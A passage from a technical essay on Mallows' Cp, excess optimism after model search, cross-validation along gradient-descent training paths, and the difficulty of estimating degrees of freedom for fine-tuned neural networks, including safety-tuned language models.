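where φ is the standard normal density and uⱼ is the true coefficient of predictor j in standard errors. Minimising Cp corresponds to t = √2. Each useless predictor then costs 0.415 degrees of freedom, as before. A very strong one costs almost nothing, because the rule keeps it in nearly every sample. The cost is highest, at about 0.575, for a coefficient near 1.4 standard errors, which the rule keeps about half the time. Fifty predictors of that strength would make the smallest Cp estimate too low by about 57σ², so weak real effects can cause more bias than pure noise.

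The search also adds more degrees of freedom when candidates compete closely. In one of Tibshirani's examples, 10 of 100 predictors have coefficients of 8 standard errors and the rest have coefficients of zero. With a threshold that selects ten predictors on average, the search picks the right ten almost every time and adds almost no degrees of freedom. With a threshold that selects five on average, it adds over 30, because many sets of five fit about equally well.

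The formula requires orthogonal predictors, but *Degrees of Freedom for Piecewise Lipschitz Estimators* (2016) proved that, for best-subset selection in general, the degrees of freedom exceed the average number of selected predictors. In a simulation by Tibshirani with ten correlated predictors, the selected subsets averaged just under three predictors but had about nine degrees of freedom.

The lasso also selects variables, but its degrees of freedom equal the average number it selects, because shrinking their coefficients exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by the search. Ridge regression keeps every variable, so it has no search degrees of freedom, but choosing its shrinkage constant from the data can still produce excess optimism.

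### A missing term in the 2019 bounds

Tibshirani and Rosset also derived upper bounds on the excess for subset regression with a signal, but one of their equations left out a term. Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021) found and corrected the error in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*.

The responses are y = μ + ε, so the fitted values Hy consist of fitted signal, Hμ, and fitted noise, Hε. Both can have a covariance with the noise:

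df = (E[ε · Hε] + E[ε · Hμ]) / σ²

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. If H is fixed in advance, so is Hμ, and the second term is zero because the noise averages zero. But if the noise influences which H the procedure chooses, the fitted signal varies with the noise too. This is the term that the 2019 equation omitted. When there is no signal, μ is zero and Hμ is zero for every H. The missing term then vanishes, so the bound of 10 for nested models and Breiman's calculation are both unaffected.

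When there is a signal, the missing term can account for most of the excess. If one predictor has a true coefficient of √2 standard errors, exactly at the Cp threshold, the excess is 0.575 degrees of freedom, and the missing term accounts for 0.554 of that. The rule keeps this predictor, and so its signal enters the fit, mainly in samples where the noise has the same sign as the signal.

For N candidate subsets, Cauchois and colleagues proved that

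excess df ≤ C × [√(r log N) + log N × (1 + log⁺(log N / r))]

r is any number at least as large as the best candidate's expected squared distance from the true means, divided by σ². C is an unspecified constant, and log⁺ is the logarithm, or zero if the logarithm is negative. If one candidate includes every predictor that matters, has p* predictors, and p* is at least comparable to log N, the bound simplifies to a multiple of √(p* log N). This grows very slowly with the number of candidates, rising by less than half when the number goes from 51 to 5,100. With all subsets of p predictors, however, log N is proportional to p. Because C is unspecified, the bound gives only a rate of growth, and an analyst could not add it to a reported error.

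The corrected bound still supports the main conclusion of the 2019 analysis. If the best candidate's squared distance from the truth is much larger than σ² log N, the excess is small by comparison. The new proof also extends this to most linear smoothers, including nearest-neighbour averages. But another 2019 result, that the search adds at most 2.29 degrees of freedom per predictor at any threshold, cannot be right, because Tibshirani's exact formula gives 3.19 per predictor when the threshold and the true coefficients are all 8 standard errors.

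### Can excess optimism be negative?

Tibshirani and Rosset proved that excess optimism is never negative for least-squares subsets, for shrinkage by a common factor, and for soft-thresholding, which moves every value towards zero by the same amount and sets the small ones to zero. They expected this to hold for any "reasonable" family of estimators. However, they had no general proof and did not rule out odd exceptions. Cauchois and colleagues still called the general claim a conjecture in 2021, and nobody seems to have published a proof or a counterexample since.

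Without some restriction on the candidates, however, the claim is false, even for two linear smoothers. Suppose two responses y₁ and y₂ have true means 100 and 0 and independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The candidates are:

| Candidate | Prediction for the first response | Prediction for the second response |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7y₁ − 0.4y₂ | −0.4y₁ + 0.4y₂ |
| B | 0.6y₁ − 0.3y₂ | −0.3y₁ + 0.15y₂ |

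Both rules predict very poorly, with average predictions of (70, −40) and (60, −30). Minimising SURE selects A mainly when the noise in y₂ is positive, which is also when A is closer to the true means, by a wider margin than estimated. The smallest estimate averages 2,501.5 and the selected rule's expected error is 2,493.8, so the reported error is too high by 7.7 on average.

No sensible analyst would use such rules, and the example does not affect the cases for which Tibshirani and Rosset proved their result. The example works because the candidates' predictions depend on the same noise as the choice between them. By contrast, choosing among finished checkpoints scored on held-out prompts cannot give a lower expected error than that of the best checkpoint.

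### Choosing well and reporting badly

Defenders of Cp can reply that choosing a model and reporting its error are separate jobs. Combining the definition of excess optimism with the inequality for the smallest estimate gives a guarantee that Tibshirani and Rosset proved for any family of candidates:

error of the chosen model ≤ error of the best candidate + excess optimism

The amount by which the reported error is too low therefore also limits how much the agronomist can lose by choosing the wrong model. The proof requires only an unbiased estimate for each candidate, so it also covers choosing on held-out data. When all coefficients are shrunk by the same factor, the total error of the chosen fit is within 4σ² of the best fit's, however many coefficients there are.

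A large excess, though, does not show whether Cp chose a good model. With the 50 noise predictors, 28.6σ² of the 41.5σ² comes from choosing a worse model than the empty one, and the other 12.9σ² comes from the smallest estimate falling below the empty model's error. In Breiman's simulation with 21 weak coefficients, most of the excess came from the estimate being too low. The model with the smallest Cp had a squared distance of 35.1, not far above the 29.9 of the best model in each repetition, but its Cp value put the distance at 6.6. With three strong coefficients, Cp chose a model with a distance of 24.1 when 3.1 was possible, and it also estimated that model's error poorly.

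Some researchers now explicitly separate selection from error estimation. *Smooth Hard-Thresholding for Singular Values with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimate* (2026) minimises SURE to choose a threshold for removing noise from a matrix, but does not treat the minimum as an unbiased estimate of the resulting error.

### Estimating the excess by repeating the search

To report the winner's error, an analyst can estimate the excess and add it back. Tibshirani and Rosset do this with a parametric bootstrap like Efron's, but repeat the entire search on each artificial data set, which is made by adding fresh Gaussian noise to the chosen model's fitted values. The analyst subtracts the average degrees of freedom that Cp counted from the degrees of freedom given by the bootstrap covariances, then multiplies the difference by 2σ² to get the correction. The method still works when the chosen model jumps,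 because it uses covariances rather than slopes.

For the 50 noise predictors, this estimate of the excess averages 21.4 degrees of freedom, and the true value is 20.8. Adding the correction raises the reported error per observation from 0.87 to 1.30, close to the true value of 1.29.

The bootstrap is less accurate when there are many real effects to estimate. Tibshirani and Rosset tested it on shrinkage and soft-thresholding with between 10 and 5,000 means, each observed once. It was accurate when all the means were zero, but tended to underestimate the excess when some were nonzero and their number was large. It could greatly underestimate both the actual and the counted degrees of freedom, but its estimate of the difference between them remained fairly accurate.

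Breiman's remedy, the little bootstrap, adds a small amount of extra noise to the observed responses, repeats the variable selection, and measures how much of the added noise reaches the fitted values. Its estimates were nearly unbiased for the models of each size that the deletion procedure produced. But when Breiman chose the size with the smallest estimate, that estimate was too low on average. With 21 weak coefficients and 600 observations, it averaged 32.0, while the chosen model's actual squared distance averaged 37.8. To avoid this bias, the correction has to cover every choice the analyst makes, including the final choice of size.

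*Prediction error after model search* (2016) also perturbs the data. Its estimate, averaged over many perturbations, converges to the error of the whole search as the sample grows. All three methods refit the candidates to artificial responses many times, which is easy for a regression with 50 predictors but takes a lot of compute for a model that needs days to train.

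## Checkpoints of gradient descent in a linear model

Developers train neural networks by some form of gradient descent. They start from initial weights and repeatedly move them a small distance in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. The weights after each step are a possible checkpoint. When the model is linear and the error is squared error, the theory of Cp applies exactly to every checkpoint.

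### Every step is a linear smoother

Suppose the agronomist has n plots and a matrix X with one row of predictors per plot. Instead of solving for the least-squares coefficients directly, the agronomist sets them all to zero and improves them step by step. If m(t) stands for the fitted values after t steps and δ for the step size, each step changes the fitted values by

m(t) = m(t − 1) + δK(y − m(t − 1)), where K = XXᵀ/n

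Subtracting both sides from y shows that every step multiplies the residuals by the same matrix, I − δK. At the start the fitted values are zero and the residuals are y, so after t steps

y − m(t) = (I − δK)ᵗ y

m(t) = [I − (I − δK)ᵗ] y

The matrix in square brackets depends on the predictors, the step size and the number of steps, but not on the yields. The checkpoint at step t is therefore a linear smoother, and its degrees of freedom are the trace of that matrix:

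df(t) = Σ [1 − (1 − δsⱼ)ᵗ]

where the sⱼ are the eigenvalues of K. As in ridge regression, each eigenvalue belongs to one direction, and its term in the sum is the share of the data in that direction that the fit has absorbed so far.

With three predictors whose eigenvalues are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and a step size of 1, the first step fits all of the first direction, a tenth of the second and a hundredth of the third, for a total of 1.11 degrees of freedom. After 10 steps the shares are 1, 0.65 and 0.10, for a total of 1.75. After 100 steps they are 1, 1 and 0.63, for a total of 2.63. The model has three coefficients throughout, but it only approaches three degrees of freedom after about a thousand steps. *Early Stopping for Regression Trees* (2025) uses the trace in place of time, so that a training run passes through models of 1, 2 and 3 effective dimensions.

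The fit stays linear under several changes to training. If training starts from fixed nonzero coefficients, as fine-tuning does, the fitted values gain a constant that doesn't covary with the noise. Step sizes may change on a schedule. The agronomist may also use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of plots, as long as the yields don't influence which plots enter a batch. The trace is then no longer a simple sum over eigenvalues, but it still gives the degrees of freedom.

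### Scoring the checkpoints with Cp

To see Cp at work, let there be ten plots with noise variance 1. Suppose the true means have a squared length of 25 in the first direction, 4 in the second and 0 in the third, so that anything the fit learns in the third direction is noise. The expected values per plot are:

| Step | Degrees of freedom | Training error | Penalty | Cp estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
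| 0 | 0 | 3.900 | 0 | 3.900 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.203 | 0.222 | 1.425 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 0.843 | 0.349 | 1.192 |
| 100 | 2.63 | 0.713 | 0.527 | 1.240 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 0.700 | 0.600 | 1.300 |

Training error falls at every step. The Cp estimate, which on average equals each checkpoint's fixed-input error, falls until the fit has learned most of the second direction, then rises as the fit absorbs noise from the third. Of the five checkpoints, step 10 has the lowest Cp on average.

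With a single harvest, the agronomist will often rank steps 10 and 100 in the wrong order, because the difference between their Cp values has a standard deviation of about 0.11, more than twice its expected size of 0.05. The lowest of the five Cp values will also underestimate the chosen checkpoint's error, as any minimum of Cp does.

Statisticians have tried rules of this kind for deciding when to stop training. *Early stopping and non-parametric regression* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2013) derived a different stopping rule that needs no held-out data. In its simulations, that rule compared favourably with stopping by Stein's estimate, the general form of Cp. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) studied a variant of gradient descent in which each coefficient is a product of two numbers. Stopping this variant by an approximate Stein estimate generally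 worked less well than using held-out data or cross-validation.

### Generalized and leave-one-out cross-validation

Cp estimates fixed-input error, whereas cross-validation directly estimates error at new inputs. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the agronomist removes one plot, fits the model to the others, and predicts the missing yield. She repeats this for every plot and averages the squared prediction errors to get the estimate.

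For least squares and ridge regression nobody needs to refit anything, because a shortcut gives the same answer:

leave-one-out residual = ordinary residual / (1 − Hᵢᵢ)

Here Hᵢᵢ is the weight of plot i's yield in its own fitted value. Generalized cross-validation (GCV) replaces each of these weights by their average, df/n:

GCV = training error / (1 − df/n)²

When df/n is small, GCV is close to training error × (1 + 2df/n), which is Cp with the training error used as the noise variance. With many coefficients, GCV and Cp differ widely. In the earlier least-squares example with 80 coefficients, the new-input error was 5.21, while Cp gives 1.80 on average and GCV gives 0.20/0.2² = 5.00. GCV comes close to the new-input error using only the training error and the trace.

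GCV is also consistent for ridge regression with many predictors: its error vanishes as the data set grows. Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as ridge regression, since both fit the directions of large variation first. One would therefore expect GCV to work for checkpoints too.

### GCV fails along the training path

*Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* (Patil, Wu and Tibshirani, 2024) proves that generalized cross-validation (GCV) is inconsistent for the error on new inputs at almost every stopping time. The result holds even under favourable conditions: a correct linear model, Gaussian noise, and independent Gaussian predictors of equal variance. In the proof, the number of predictors p grows in proportion to the number of observations n, and the step size shrinks while the step size times the number of steps stays fixed.

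Their main simulation used 3,000 observations, a step size of 0.01 and noise variance 1, with either 1,500 or 6,000 predictors. In the larger model GCV strayed far from the true error. The size of the discrepancy follows from the large-sample formulas in their proof. If the squared coefficients add up to 5, these give:

| p/n | Steps | df/n | Training error | Cp | GCV | New-input error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
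| 0.5 | 100 | 0.27 | 1.23 | 1.78 | 2.33 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1.48 | 1.90 | 1.85 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 1.79 | 4.55 | 4.15 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.0008 | 1.99 | 18.8 | 4.45 |

With fewer predictors than observations, GCV is off by less than 10%, first too low and then slightly too high. With twice as many predictors as observations, it is 10% too high after 100 steps and too high by a factor of four after 1,000. If training continues, GCV grows without limit while the true error levels off at 4.5. Cp, computed with the known noise variance, is correct for fixed inputs in every row, but in the last two rows it is less than half the error on new inputs.

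The choice of checkpoint is affected much less. With p/n = 2, the error on new inputs is lowest after about 150 steps, at 4.13. Minimising GCV would stop training after about 50 steps, at an error of 4.33. Minimising Cp would stop it after about 100, at 4.15, but the agronomist would then report an error of 1.79. So a correction based on degrees of freedom can badly misstate a checkpoint's error on new inputs even when the model is linear, the new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the trace is exact.

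### Why the shortcut breaks

To derive the leave-one-out shortcut, we remove plot i, fit ridge regression to the remaining plots, and predict plot i's yield. We then put the plot back with this prediction in place of its real yield. The fit already passes through the new point, so adding it doesn't change the fit. Some algebra on this enlarged data set then gives the shortcut's division by 1 − Hᵢᵢ.

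The trick fails for a gradient descent checkpoint because the inserted value matches the prediction only at the final step. At earlier steps the prediction was different, so the inserted point changed the coefficients. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani showed that the trick works again if the inserted value changes at every step to match the current prediction. They also explain the failure by describing a checkpoint as the solution of a ridge-like problem whose penalty depends on X, so that removing a plot changes the penalty as well as the data.

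The difference appears after one step of training. Suppose plot i has a yield of 2 and a weight of 0.5 in its own fitted value, and the other plots contribute 1. The fitted value is 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the residual is 0 and the shortcut gives 0/(1 − 0.5) = 0. Taking the same step without plot i removes its contribution, so the prediction is 1 and the leave-one-out residual is 2 − 1 = 1. Because the coefficients started at zero, plot i's contribution to the step was proportional to its whole yield, not to its final residual.

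GCV's averaging makes the problem worse late in training. GCV divides the training error, which depends on the squares of the shares not yet learned, by the square of their average. In ridge regression with a weak penalty, these shares all shrink at the same rate, so the ratio levels off. In gradient descent, they shrink exponentially more slowly in the slow directions than in the fast ones. When there are more predictors than observations, a few slow directions eventually dominate both the training error and the average, which drives the ratio up.

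### What leave-one-out costs

Leave-one-out cross-validation does work when each observation is actually left out. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani proved that its largest error over all steps of the path tends to zero as the data set grows. This result holds under weaker conditions than their negative result. It allows a nonlinear true relationship and correlated predictors, although the number of steps must grow somewhat more slowly than the number of observations.

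Because the leave-one-out estimates are accurate at all steps at once, the checkpoint with the lowest estimate is, in the limit, as good as the best checkpoint on the path. The lowest estimate also converges to the selected checkpoint's true error, so the bias from taking the minimum disappears in large samples. The theorem does not give the size of this bias for a given data set, and it covers a single training path, not a search over many runs.

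The method also estimates the distribution of errors, including the share of new cases whose prediction misses by more than a given amount. That share is perhaps the closest thing in linear regression to a failure rate. In a test with 2,500 observations, 5,000 predictors, a mildly nonlinear relationship and heavy-tailed noise, prediction intervals built from the leave-one-out errors covered new responses at about the intended rate along the entire path.

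Leave-one-out requires n additional training runs. When p is close to n, doing this for k steps takes on the order of n³k operations. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani derived an exact recursive formula that needs about n³ + n²k + nk². For 3,000 observations and 1,000 steps, ignoring constants, the formula reduces 27 trillion operations to 39 billion, compared with 9 billion for training once. They do not consider the formula practical for large problems, and it requires a linear model. Without such a formula, a developer who fine-tunes on 10,000 examples would have to repeat the fine-tuning 10,000 times.

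Leaving out a fifth or a tenth of the data at a time takes less computation, but it is biased when p is comparable to n because each fit uses fewer observations than the final model. Testing the final model on unseen data avoids this bias.

A third option is to approximate the effect of removing an observation without retraining. *Simultaneous analysis of approximate leave-one-out cross-validation and mean-field inference II* (2026) analyses a method that does this with a single Newton step from the full fit. The formula requires the gradient of the penalized training loss to be zero at the full fit, which is true of a model trained to convergence but not of a checkpoint saved before then.

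### Corrections that remember every earlier step

The one-step example also suggests a repair. Plot i pulled on the coefficients in proportion to its residual at the start, so the correction should add back part of that starting residual:

corrected residual = residual after one step + (df/n) × residual at the start

This is the first case of an estimator that Bellec and Tan (2024) proposed in *Uncertainty quantification for iterative algorithms in linear models*. At later steps, the estimator adds a weighted combination of the residuals from all earlier checkpoints. The mean square of the result estimates the error on new inputs. Computing the weights requires a table of traces, one for each pair of steps, whereas Cp and GCV each use only one trace.

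For one large step of size 0.5, with p/n = 0.5 and the signal and noise from the table above, the corrected estimate is 3.00 in large samples, which equals the new-input error, while GCV gives 2.89. Bellec and Tan proved that for Gaussian predictors the estimate is typically within a multiple of 1/√n of the new-input error at any fixed step. The estimate needs no retraining, and it also covers accelerated gradient descent and penalties such as the lasso's.

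*Estimating Generalization Performance Along the Trajectory of Proximal SGD in Robust Regression* (Tan and Bellec, 2024) extends the method to random batches, which neural network training uses. A direct extension failed in simulations when each batch held a tenth of the data. Tan and Bellec fixed this by also using the observations outside the current batch. With 10,000 observations, up to 12,000 predictors, batches of 2,000 and 100 steps, the estimates followed the true error closely.

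The proof guarantees much less than the simulations show. Its error bound grows so quickly with the number of steps T that it is uninformative once T exceeds roughly log n / log log n, which is about four for 10,000 observations. The proof also requires every batch to contain a fixed fraction of the data, but batches in language-model training usually contain only a tiny fraction.

Later papers have relaxed other conditions. In *Gradient descent inference in empirical risk minimization*, Han and Xu (2024) allow non-Gaussian predictors, yes-or-no outcomes, and losses with many local minima. They contrast their method with the degrees-of-freedom adjustment used for converged fits. In August 2026, Tan and Bellec published *Generalization Error Estimation for Primal-Dual Algorithms in Non-Smooth Regression*, which handles losses that have no gradient at some points, such as absolute error. Its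 correction also combines quantities from all earlier steps.

*Precise gradient descent training dynamics for finite-width multi-layer neural networks* (Han and Imaizumi, 2025) gives the result nearest to a neural network. With a few extra calculations during training, its method consistently estimates the error on new inputs at every step, even before training converges. The method works for networks with several layers, and Han and Imaizumi consider an extension to large-batch stochastic gradient descent straightforward.

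Han and Imaizumi's theory, however, assumes data much simpler than text. The predictors are independent of one another, and the outcome depends on them only through a single weighted sum, plus noise. The words in a prompt are far from independent, and whether a model's response is harmful does not depend on a single weighted sum of them. The theory also keeps the network's width and depth fixed while the numbers of observations and predictors grow. Han and Imaizumi argue that this is more realistic than theories of infinitely wide networks, and they list GPT-3 among networks of modest width.

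## Where the Cp assumptions fail for a fine-tuned neural network

Fine-tuning a language model is gradient descent from fixed starting weights, like the agronomist's training run, but a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Efron's optimism theorem still applies because it holds for any fitting rule. However, the developer usually has no way to compute the covariances between responses and fitted values. For reinforcement learning, it is not even clear which covariances to compute.

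### A smoothing matrix that depends on the responses

In a linear model, how much each response influences each fitted value depends only on the predictors and the training schedule. In a network, it also depends on the current weights, which earlier training steps have adjusted to fit the responses.

A network with two weights shows why this matters. Its prediction is the product of the weights, which both start at √0.1, and its only training response is 1. If the training steps are tiny, the prediction moves from 0.1 towards 1 and is always a weighted average of the starting value and the response. When it reaches 0.5, the response's share of that average is about 0.44, since 0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.1 ≈ 0.5.

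In a linear model, that 0.44 would be the response's contribution to the degrees of freedom. But if we raise the response slightly and train this network for the same length of time, the prediction rises by 0.77 times as much, because a larger response also makes the network learn faster. Stein's formula uses the 0.77, averaged over the noise, so a trace built from weights like the 0.44 would count too few degrees of freedom.

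The theorem holds, and so does Stein's formula for smooth fits, but the trace shortcut fails. Finding the slopes another way is hard. Tibshirani notes that even many basic procedures that adapt to the data lack explicit answers, and those procedures are far simpler than a language model.

### Counting parameters

Without a trace, a developer might fall back on the number of parameters. Fine-tuning 7 billion weights on 10,000 examples would then give a penalty of

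2σ²p/n = 2σ² × 7,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,400,000σ²

This is absurd, since even a model that copies all the noise in its training data has a fixed-input error of only 2σ². The mistake is to treat the parameter count as the trace. The two are equal only for least squares without redundant predictors, and a linear model with more coefficients than observations always has redundant predictors. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar explain in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that the least-squares solution with the smallest coefficients then has only n well-determined dimensions. Even a linear model with 7 billion coefficients would have at most 10,000 degrees of freedom here.

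The count can also be too low. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, trained small networks on 200 yes-or-no outcomes that had nothing to do with the inputs. They flipped some of the outcomes, retrained the network, and measured how far each prediction followed its own outcome. With ten hidden units and the weakest penalty on large weights that they tried, the results were:

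| Inputs | Parameters | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| 2 yes-or-no | 41 | 3.7 |
| 2 continuous | 41 | 39 |
| 4 continuous | 61 | 100 |
| 8 continuous | 101 | 178 |

Two yes-or-no inputs have only four combinations, so the network can make only four different predictions, however many weights it has. With eight continuous inputs, every case has different input values, and a network with 101 parameters fits as much noise as a least-squares model with 178 coefficients. Across these four rows, the parameter count ranges from eleven times the right number to little more than half of it.

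### Networks that reproduce their training data

A large enough network can learn to reproduce every training response, noise included. It then has n degrees of freedom and a Cp estimate of 2σ², like the curve through every observed yield. Every other checkpoint that reproduces the data gets the same estimate.

The theorem and the computation are both correct in this case. These checkpoints have the same fixed-input error because they make identical predictions at the training inputs, but they can behave very differently on other inputs. Suppose two checkpoints both refuse all the harmful prompts in their training data. One may have learned to recognise dangerous requests, while the other reacts to a few phrases that those prompts happen to share. When users make the same requests without those phrases, the first checkpoint will refuse and the second will give harmful answers.

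Cp can overestimate or underestimate the error on new inputs. Patil and colleagues point out that some models reproduce noisy training data and still approach the lowest possible error on new inputs, σ², as the data set grows. Cp is then twice that error. In the linear training run with twice as many predictors as observations, Cp late in training was less than half the error on new inputs.

When models grow past the size at which they can reproduce their training data, their error on new inputs often falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Fixed-input error cannot show this second fall, because it stays at 2σ² however much larger the model becomes. Curth and colleagues give this as one reason why statisticians who worked with fixed inputs had not reported double descent.

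Since such a network leaves no residuals, the developer would also have to estimate σ² from other data, for example by having several people answer the same prompts.

### Safety tuning without noisy responses

Safety tuning does supply responses when it uses supervised fine-tuning. The developer gives the model a written answer to each prompt, and the model learns to predict it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Another writer would have chosen other words, so each token is a noisy outcome with many possible categories. *Degrees of Freedom in Deep Neural Networks* (Gao and Jojic, 2016) extends Efron's result for deviance to such outcomes, so the theory covers the error in predicting the next token.

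A failure rate is a different quantity because it comes from a grader's verdicts on text the model generates, and a model can get better at predicting the training answers without failing less often. Treating the verdicts as the responses would not work either, because the desired verdict is "acceptable" for every prompt. There is then no noise, as with undisputed refusal labels, and the degrees of freedom are zero divided by zero.

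Reinforcement learning also removes the fixed list of responses. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. After the first update, the data depend on weights that training has changed. The grader's mistakes act as a kind of noise. If the grader happens to score a harmful answer too highly, training makes similar answers more likely, and the average training score overstates how well the model behaves, which is optimism in the ordinary sense. But the final checkpoint may never write that answer again, so there is no fitted value to pair with the mistaken score, and Efron's theorem does not apply to this procedure as it stands.

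Part of the process may still fit the theory. Many developers first train a separate reward model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, then use it to score the language model's answers. Those judgements are noisy yes-or-no outcomes collected before the reward model is trained, so the theorem applies to the reward model's own training error. It does not extend to the language model trained on those scores.

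### Random training and unbounded degrees of freedom

Two fine-tuning runs on the same data usually end with different weights, because each run shuffles the examples differently. The theorem still holds, because its averages can include that randomness. The many local minima in a network's training error are a harder problem, because a small change in the responses can send training towards a different minimum.

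Janson, Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Effective Degrees of Freedom*, give an extreme example with only two observations. Both true means are 10,000 and the noise variance is 1. The model may use only one coefficient, so least squares fits the larger response exactly and predicts zero for the other. Which response is larger depends on the noise, so each fitted value jumps between zero and about 10,000. The degrees of freedom come to about 5,640, and a simulation with 100,000 repetitions gave 5,630.

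They also studied methods that minimise squared error over a closed, non-convex set of allowed fits, where a mixture of two allowed fits may not be allowed. They proved that for any such set, there are some true means at which the degrees of freedom grow without limit as the noise shrinks. Milder cases arise in ordinary regression. In one data set with 50 observations and 15 predictors, the best subsets of several sizes below 15 had more than 15 degrees of freedom, though they tried a few data sets before finding a clear example.

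However, optimism can stay bounded even when degrees of freedom are unbounded. In the example with two observations, training error is too low by about 5,640 per observation, but that is only about 0.01% of the training error, which is about 50 million because the model predicts zero for a response near 10,000. In the general result, degrees of freedom grow roughly in proportion to 1/σ, but the penalty multiplies them by σ², so it shrinks towards zero along with the noise. Janson and colleagues conclude that "degrees of freedom" is a misleading name for model size, but they agree that the quantity measures optimism correctly.

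Their result does not transfer directly to fine-tuning, which normally stops before it reaches a minimum. If a network can reproduce any set of responses, the set of allowed fits is also convex, and an exact fit has n degrees of freedom. But their result rules out any general formula for calculating a penalty from the size of a non-convex model. The developer has to estimate the degrees of freedom from the data because they depend on the unknown true means.

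### Perturbing the responses and training again

The statistician Jianming Ye proposed a way to do this in 1998. Like Breiman's little bootstrap, Ye's method repeatedly adds a little noise to the responses and refits the model. It then regresses each fitted value on its own perturbed response and adds up the slopes. Ye called the target "generalized degrees of freedom", defined as the sum of the rates at which each average fitted value changes with its own true mean:

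df = Σ ∂E[mᵢ]/∂μᵢ

For Gaussian noise, Ye's definition equals the covariance definition. It averages before taking the derivative, so it also counts jumps. For the threshold rule where Stein's formula gives 0.157, Ye's definition gives the correct 0.572, provided the added noise is large enough to trigger the jumps.

Gao and Jojic reduced the cost to a single extra training run. They draw a random number bᵢ with mean 0 and variance 1 for each response, add a tiny multiple h of it, and train again:

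df ≈ Σ bᵢ × [mᵢ(y + hb) − mᵢ(y)] / h

Perturbing one response also changes other fitted values, but those effects average out because the random numbers are independent. One draw is often enough for a large model. For least squares with 5,000 coefficients and Gaussian bᵢ, the formula gives 5,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 100, or 2%.

Both runs must use the same random seed, so they start from the same weights and see the examples in the same order. Gao and Jojic set h to 0.00001. If a different seed shifted each of 5,000 predictions by 0.01, dividing by h would turn those shifts into a random error of about 70,000 degrees of freedom.

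They tested networks with one to four hidden layers on 5,000 artificial examples and on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with 50,000 training images each. The networks had very roughly one degree of freedom per hundred parameters, and for a given number of parameters the deeper ones had fewer. Gao and Jojic then scored each network by its training deviance plus twice its degrees of freedom. They compared the resulting ranking with that of five-fold cross-validation, and did the same with the parameter count as the penalty. The rank correlations were:

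| Data | Penalty from degrees of freedom | Penalty from parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.99 | −0.67 |
| MNIST | 0.99 | −0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | −0.78 |

The corrected score picked the same network as cross-validation on all three data sets, with two training runs per network instead of five. This is good evidence that the score can choose between architectures, but much weaker evidence that it is an honest estimate of error, because the networks' ranking would stay the same if every estimate were too low by the same amount.

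Zhou and Landsittel's version flips yes-or-no outcomes instead of changing them slightly. It needs 1,000 training runs to analyse one data set of 200 observations when it flips a tenth of the outcomes at a time, and would need 20,000 if it flipped one at a time. Zhou and Landsittel also estimated an effective number of parameters from the gap between training and cross-validated log-likelihood. For the network with eight continuous inputs, this gave 404 instead of 178.

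They prefer the perturbation method because it doesn't assume that the model describes the data correctly, and because its estimates varied less. But it measures a different error from cross-validation. The perturbation method flips outcomes and tests predictions only at the training inputs. Cross-validation tests predictions at new inputs, where a network that has memorised random outcomes is often confidently wrong, and log-likelihood penalises such mistakes heavily. The error that cross-validation estimates is therefore more relevant to a developer worried about new prompts, even though the estimates are less stable.

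For a language model, a developer could use one perturbed run for every checkpoint of a fine-tuning run by comparing the two runs step by step. The second run would double the cost of fine-tuning, which developers could often afford. However, they do much of the arithmetic in 16-bit numbers, where 1.00001 rounds to 1, so the perturbation would have to be much larger. The result would also correct only the next-token error on the training prompts. It would not give a failure rate or account for the later choice of a checkpoint unless the developer repeated that choice after each perturbation.

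### Treating fine-tuning as linear

Fine-tuning may change the weights so little that the network's output is almost a linear function of them. The network then behaves like a linear regression whose predictors are the gradients of its output with respect to each weight, taken at the pretrained weights. Those gradients don't depend on the fine-tuning responses. Their inner products for each pair of examples form a fixed matrix, the neural tangent kernel, which replaces K in the agronomist's training run. Every checkpoint is then a linear smoother again, with a trace of at most n if the steps are small enough.

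Some evidence suggests that this describes language models. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested the idea on 14 language tasks to explain why fine-tuning a model with 100 million or more parameters on a couple of dozen examples does not cause overfitting. When they phrased a task as filling in a missing word, fine-tuning often, but not always, behaved like regression with a fixed kernel. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024), which uses the kernel to trace a model's predictions back to its training examples without fine-tuning, cites results in which kernel regression performed about as well as fine-tuning on both images and language.

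Similar performance is not enough for Cp, because degrees of freedom depend on how a model responds to a change in one training label, and two equally accurate models can respond very differently. Safety tuning is also a less favourable case than filling in a word, since it often uses thousands of examples and trains the model to write long answers.

The approximation can be far off, as the two-weight network shows. When the network itself predicts 0.50, a version linearised at the starting weights predicts 0.28. Raising the response moves the network's prediction by 0.77 times the increase, but the linearised prediction by 0.20 times.

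Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, improved the approximation by linearising the network again at every training step and adding up the changes. They trained a small three-layer network to tell handwritten 3s from 5s using 1,000 images. With small steps, the approximation error was negligible and orders of magnitude smaller than that of a single linearisation at the start. AdamW, which developers often use to train language models, makes larger updates, so it needed a smaller step size for the approximation to be as accurate.

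The method requires a gradient for every training and test example at every step, which Jeffares and colleagues consider likely to be prohibitive for extremely large networks. With 7 billion weights and 10,000 examples, the gradients for one step would contain 70 trillion numbers.

Even a perfect step-by-step approximation would not justify using the trace in Cp, because each new linearisation uses weights that the responses have already influenced. For the two-weight network with tiny steps, the method reproduces the prediction exactly and gives the response its correct weight of 0.44, but the slope that Stein's formula requires is 0.77.

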